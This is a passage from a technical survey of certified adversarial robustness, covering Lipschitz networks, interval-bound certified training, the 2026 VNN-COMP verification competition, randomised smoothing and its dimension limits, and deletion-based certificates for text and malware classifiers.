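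The product is exact when every layer preserves distances, as orthogonal matrices do, but keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) change each matrix by a small approximate rotation at every step and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. Their networks therefore use shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions. These methods let them train networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raise certified accuracy at l2 radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

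An l2 certificate guarantees little against l-infinity perturbations of large images. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the largest l-infinity ball inside the l2 ball of radius 1 has radius 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale.

### Rotations and camera movements

VeriVis could list every rotated image because its rotation procedure rounds pixel positions to a grid. When software blends neighbouring pixels instead, the rotated image's pixel values change continuously with the angle. A simple certificate bounds each pixel separately over the whole range of angles and then applies IBP, but these bounds include images that no rotation produces. Suppose that as an image turns by 10 degrees, pixel A brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 while pixel B darkens steadily from 0.4 to 0.2. A margin of 0.7 − A − B is then always 0.1. The separate bounds allow A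 and B to both be 0.4, which gives a minimum margin of −0.1.

DeepG, which Balunović and co-workers published in 2019, bounds each pixel above and below by linear functions of the angle. A is 0.2 + 0.02θ and B is 0.4 − 0.02θ, where θ is the angle in degrees. The angle cancels, and the bound on the margin is exact. Real pixel values follow curves, so DeepG fits a line to the values at sampled angles, calculates how far the true value could cross the line between samples, and moves the line by that amount so that it is valid for the whole range. The same method handles scaling, shearing and shifts. Since these changes have only a few parameters, splitting a wide range into many short ones is computationally practical.

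VNN-COMP includes a benchmark on camera movement, MetaRoom, which uses the simpler approach of giving each pixel a separate range. A proof is still valid for every movement in the benchmark's range, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 tasks, but the movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, are much smaller than those of a robot's camera.

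A perturbation set can also be the set of outputs of another network. In one benchmark, a generative network turns a handwritten digit and a few extra numbers into a sheared version of the digit. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and bounds its output over a ball of values for the extra numbers. Six tools settled all 72 tasks. The proofs cover only the shears that the generator can produce.

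### Training networks that are easier to certify

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound, usually computed with IBP. Most recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss under attack. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example, so its loss can miss a worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

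Training methods based on IBP currently give the best results, as Kaulen and colleagues note, even though other methods compute tighter bounds. Jovanović and co-workers suggested in 2021 that this happens because tighter relaxations can make the loss harder to minimise. A common rule in CROWN sets the lower slope α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose l = −1 and a small change in the weights raises u from 0.99 to 1.01. The minimum of the lower line then drops from 0 to −1, so the bound jumps. IBP bounds change continuously with the weights. Training also adapts the network to the bound used in the loss. With IBP, weights that produce wide intervals raise the loss, so intervals can be much tighter on a network trained this way than on an ordinary one.

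Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
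| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At radius 2/255, the wide network's robust accuracy on these images is between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the undecided images it classifies robustly. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

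At radius 8/255, certified accuracy is less than half of the 74.97% that the best adversarially trained network achieves under AutoAttack. The gap exists mainly because the certified network is much less accurate, even on clean images. Weak proofs explain little of it, since the verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided.

Kaulen and colleagues find that progress at this radius has stalled. With careful tuning, plain IBP from 2018 reaches 35.35%. The newer methods help at radius 2/255, where MTL-IBP reaches 64.54% and IBP reaches 55.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues report 30.67%, which is higher than the figure in the table, but they chose the training settings on the test images, as is common in this field. When they instead chose the settings for CIFAR-10 on held-out training images, the results were almost always worse.

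Verification is also slow. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were chosen as best.

### The 2026 verification competition

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026, most of them on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

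The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks. The time limit for VGG16 is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
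| ImageNet (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN settled every task for the largest network, though some of them let the adversary change only a single pixel. It failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, whose attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. The traffic-sign networks round their weights or internal signals to +1 or −1, and no tool proved robustness for any of these networks.

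These counts are not certified accuracies, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple CROWN bound could already certify. The transformer benchmark also excludes images on which an attack succeeded.

### False proofs and rounding errors

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have better bounds for attention layers, but its result needs independent confirmation because this benchmark had no known counterexamples that could have exposed a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

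Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that such reports are not proofs.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN received one. The penalties may not all be for false proofs, because the competition also penalises a tool that reports a counterexample without supplying a valid one.

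Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded ones, so a proof can be wrong even when the algorithm is right. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computed from left to right, 10^8 + 1 − 10^8 gives 0, but 10^8 − 10^8 + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give the same input different scores. If a verifier proves a margin of only 10^−7, rounding in the deployed network may still change the label. The verifier's own bounds also contain rounding errors. PyRAT accounts for these when it runs on a CPU. If a tool does not, a user can require a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error.

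Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay outside the perturbation set by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10^−4, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software. In the long term, they want to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

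### Using a certificate on new inputs

Certifying test images gives an estimate of how often a network is robust, but it does not cover new images. A deployed system receives an input z that someone may have altered by up to ε. If the system certifies that the network gives the same label to every input within ε of z, then the original input has that label too. Any attack has therefore left the label unchanged, although the label may be wrong. Lipschitz certificates are fast enough to compute for every input, while a search that takes several minutes is usually too slow.

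For text, the set that a tool certifies may differ from the set of paraphrases that matter. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and a small network classifies it. One class consists of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing the variants' lists. Two tools settled all 1,080 tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Each proof covers every point in a box, including points that no sentence produces. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the network may misclassify it.

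## Certifying a classifier by averaging over random noise

The bounds in the last section come from a network's weights, and on large networks they are often slow to compute or too loose. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels that a classifier outputs, so it works for classifiers of any size or design. It builds a new, smoothed classifier g from an existing base classifier f. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to x many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

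g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ξ) = c ), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each input value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. Lécuyer and co-workers proved the first robustness guarantee for such classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one that the label probabilities allow. Suppose f gives its most common label with probability p, and p is above one half. Then g gives that label to every input within an l2 distance of

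R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

### Why one probability is enough for the whole ball

The label of g at a perturbed input x + δ depends on a cloud of noisy points around x + δ. This cloud overlaps with the one around x, so f cannot behave very differently on the two. The proof finds the base classifier for which the difference is greatest:

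1. Let A be the set of points to which f gives the top label. The cloud around x puts probability p on A, and we want the lowest probability that the cloud around x + δ could put on it.
2. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
3. The worst A therefore collects the points with the lowest ratios until their probability under the first cloud reaches p. These points fill one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, shows that no other set does worse.
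4. Moving from x to x + δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. The probability of the top label falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the top label keeps a probability of at least about 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. The bound depends on the length of δ but not on its direction, so the same value of p gives a bound for infinitely many perturbations. Classifying finitely many noisy copies of x is enough to estimate p.

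A finite cover proves robustness only if the classifier's scores cannot change too fast. Smoothing guarantees this for any base classifier f, since Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance.

The base classifier could have the flat boundary in step 3, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The radius is exact for linear classifiers. For example, the classifier with weights (3, −4) has its boundary 0.6 away from the input (1, 0), and at σ = 0.5 this gives p = 0.885 and R = 0.6. For a curved boundary, the true radius of g may be larger than R.

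Being right on 99% of noisy copies of an image can certify a radius around it because the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves an image of 3,072 numbers by an l2 distance of 28, which is 24 times the certified radius. A 1% failure rate on perturbations sampled from a 3,072-dimensional ball would give almost no information about the worst perturbation in that ball.

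### What the samples can prove

For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's probability. Reusing the first 100 would make the candidate look too good, because it won on those copies.
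3. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 1.163 to about 1.145. The samples matter more when p is close to 1. Even if all n copies agree, p could still be as low as 0.001^(1/n), and this limits the radius:

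| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at any radius, but with 100,000 samples its certified radius is at most 3.81σ. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to 4.35σ.

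The certificate applies only to g, so a company that deploys the base classifier f has no guarantee, even against perturbations well inside the radius. Running g also requires classifying many noisy copies of each input. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make g abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to where the top two labels are almost equally likely.

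Each certificate also has a chance of being wrong, here at most one in 1,000. For 10,000 test images, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues, who build deterministic certificates, consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that a lower error rate would take far more samples. Their second argument is weak, because when all copies agree, cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. However, taking more samples can never reduce the chance of error to zero.

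### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useless if f cannot recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained f on such images, while Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together are also a base classifier.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths, and it normally generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Here it runs only once, at the setting that matches σ. Running all the steps produced sharper images but added false details, which misled the classifier. A newer sampler that adds no noise between steps raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy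 at σ = 1 from 35.8% with a single pass to 53.8%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

Even a single pass leaves an error equal to σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to the noise instead of the image, searching for noise that makes this error especially harmful and training the classifier on the resulting images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a guided, multi-step process by treating each step as a mechanism from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one input can affect a random output.

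### Certified accuracy and its cost

A larger σ allows larger radii to be certified, but fewer images are certified at small radii. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1, because the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 samples is 3.20σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1, they certified 50.0% at radius 0.5 and 13.1% at radius 3.

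In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each input. A perturbation might change the chosen σ, which could break the guarantee, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice is constant around the input. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error are added together. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

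The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by l2 radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Training against denoising errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| A separate σ for each input (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not given |

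The first three rows use the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. The last row describes one system, but its advantage is modest. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ordinary diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although it certified nothing at 2.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a typical sampling error of more than four points.

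Certification is slow because every noisy copy needs its own pass through the network. With 100,000 copies on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, 50,000 ImageNet images would take about 1,500 hours. Sun and colleagues, using a newer card, report 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing with a diffusion model and 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds for their own method.

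One safe way to save time is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid no matter how often one checks them.

Faster methods from 2026 give up part of the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around x and samples from the label distribution that this predicts. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, but its confidence bound covers errors from sampling the approximate distribution, not errors in the approximation. If the approximation gives p = 0.99999 when the true value is 0.9, the computed radius is 4.26σ instead of 1.28σ. *RRISE* (2026) trains a model to estimate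 the radius without sampling and calibrates it on other inputs. Such calibration controls the average error over similar inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for each one.

### The dimension barrier for l-infinity balls

As with Lipschitz certificates, dividing a certified l2 radius by √n, where n is the number of input values, gives a valid l-infinity radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 1.16 gives an l-infinity radius of 1.16/√3072, or about 0.021, which is below the usual bound of 8/255 (about 0.031).

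At small radii, this conversion is still competitive. A guarantee at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5 with a fine-tuned classifier whose clean accuracy was 91.2%. The MTL-IBP network in the last section reached 66.04% at 2/255 but only 83.54% on clean images, though unlike the fine-tuned classifier, it was not pretrained on millions of other photographs. At 8/255, the required l2 radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of images at 1.75, compared with 35.5% for the interval-trained network at 8/255.

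*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the noise does not help much. For example, a base classifier might add up all n pixel values and compare the total with a threshold. Independent noise in each pixel mostly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√n, but an attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the total by εn. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 27.7, while raising every pixel by 8/255 adds 96. At p = 0.99, the image's total is 64 from the threshold, so the attack succeeds.

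Three papers from 2020 turned such arguments into general limits, under different assumptions:

- Kumar and colleagues assume independent noise with the same symmetric, continuous distribution in every pixel. The largest certifiable l-infinity radius then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a fixed σ.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. The noise variance must then grow in proportion to n in 99% of the pixels, until the noise drowns out the picture.
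- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, even let the noise distribution vary with the input. They assume only that the certificate uses nothing but the label probabilities under noise, and they again find a limit of order 1/√n.

These results describe how the radius shrinks as images grow, but not all of them rule out a useful radius at a given image size. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Kumar and colleagues' general bound for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.064, about twice the usual radius of 8/255.

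A larger σ could also compensate for the growth in n. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each block of four by four pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a picture with 16 times as many pixels can tolerate four times the σ. The l2 radius would then grow like √n, and the l-infinity radius would stay the same. Real classifiers have not achieved this growth. Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that certified l2 radii are similar on datasets with small and large images.

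Measuring more than one probability is another way around the barrier. Li and colleagues sample from a second noise distribution, concentrated closer to x. If the base classifier makes essentially no errors on the smaller noise vectors, which together make up a fixed share of the noise, their method certifies an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√n when n is large. That gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ whatever the size of the image, so a guarantee at 8/255 would require σ of about 1.6. If the condition fails, the certificate is still valid, but its radius may be smaller.

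Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, show that a certifier can determine the true robustness of g as precisely as desired by using enough different noise distributions. In general, the number of distributions their proof needs grows exponentially with n, though knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can reduce it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains larger radii by using a bound on how fast the classifier's scores change near the input. All these methods avoid the impossibility results by using information that those results assume the certifier lacks.

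### Brightness and rotation

The dimension barrier does not apply when the attacker controls only a few parameters. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, adds noise to the parameters of a transformation. Brightness is a simple case because brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, if no pixel reaches its limit. The theorem therefore applies to the brightness parameter as if it were a one-dimensional input. With noise of 0.1 in brightness and p = 0.99, the label is guaranteed to stay the same for any brightness change up to 0.233, or about 59 of the 256 levels, regardless of the number of pixels.

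Rotations do not combine so neatly, because software blends neighbouring pixels each time it rotates an image. For these, TSS uses a finite list of angles:

1. Rotate the image to each angle on the list.
2. Calculate a bound M on the l2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest image on the list. This is the interpolation bound.
3. Use Gaussian noise on the pixels to certify each listed image. If the smoothed classifier gives all of them the correct label with a radius above M, it labels the image correctly at every angle in the range.

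Suppose the list has 601 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees, and M is 0.2. Then 601 certificates with a radius above 0.2 cover infinitely many rotations. The list is a cover, and smoothing provides the margin that a cover needs. If the attacker can also add an l2 perturbation of size r, the radius must exceed M + r. Including a brightness change of up to b, with brightness noise σ_b, raises the requirement to

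√( (M + r)² + (σb/σ_b)² )

With M = 0.2, r = 0.3, b = 0.2 and equal noise levels, that is 0.54.

The chances of error add up over the 601 certificates, so to keep the total below one in 1,000, each can have an error chance of at most about 1.7 in a million. Using 100,000 noisy copies for every angle would also take 60 million passes through the network. TSS avoids much of this work by sampling in small batches and stopping at each angle once the radius is large enough.

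### Deleting parts of a text at random

Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to words or bytes, so *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of the input with probability q instead. The base classifier labels what is left, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label across these random deletions. The certificate covers every sequence within a given edit distance of the input, which is the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

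Random deletions protect against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability q^r, the random deletions remove all r replacements, and what is left could equally have come from the original text. The top label's probability therefore falls by at most 1 − q^r. If an attacker inserts words, deleting them likewise restores the original. The label is safe as long as

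p − (1 − q^r) > 1/2

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.9, this holds for up to six edits. It covers every choice of words and positions, but not a spammer who appends a seventh word.

A larger radius requires more deletion. Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a network that detects malicious programs from their raw bytes, and certified 91% accuracy against edits of up to 128 bytes. By the formula above, a radius of 128 at p = 0.99 requires deleting about 99.5% of the bytes, so the classifier has to recognise a program from the remaining 0.5%.

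*CERT-ED* (2024) randomly deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a text and fine-tunes the base classifier on the shortened texts so that it can handle the missing tokens. A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 30 words of a 300-word review but only about one word of a ten-word message. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore adapts the deletion rate to the input.
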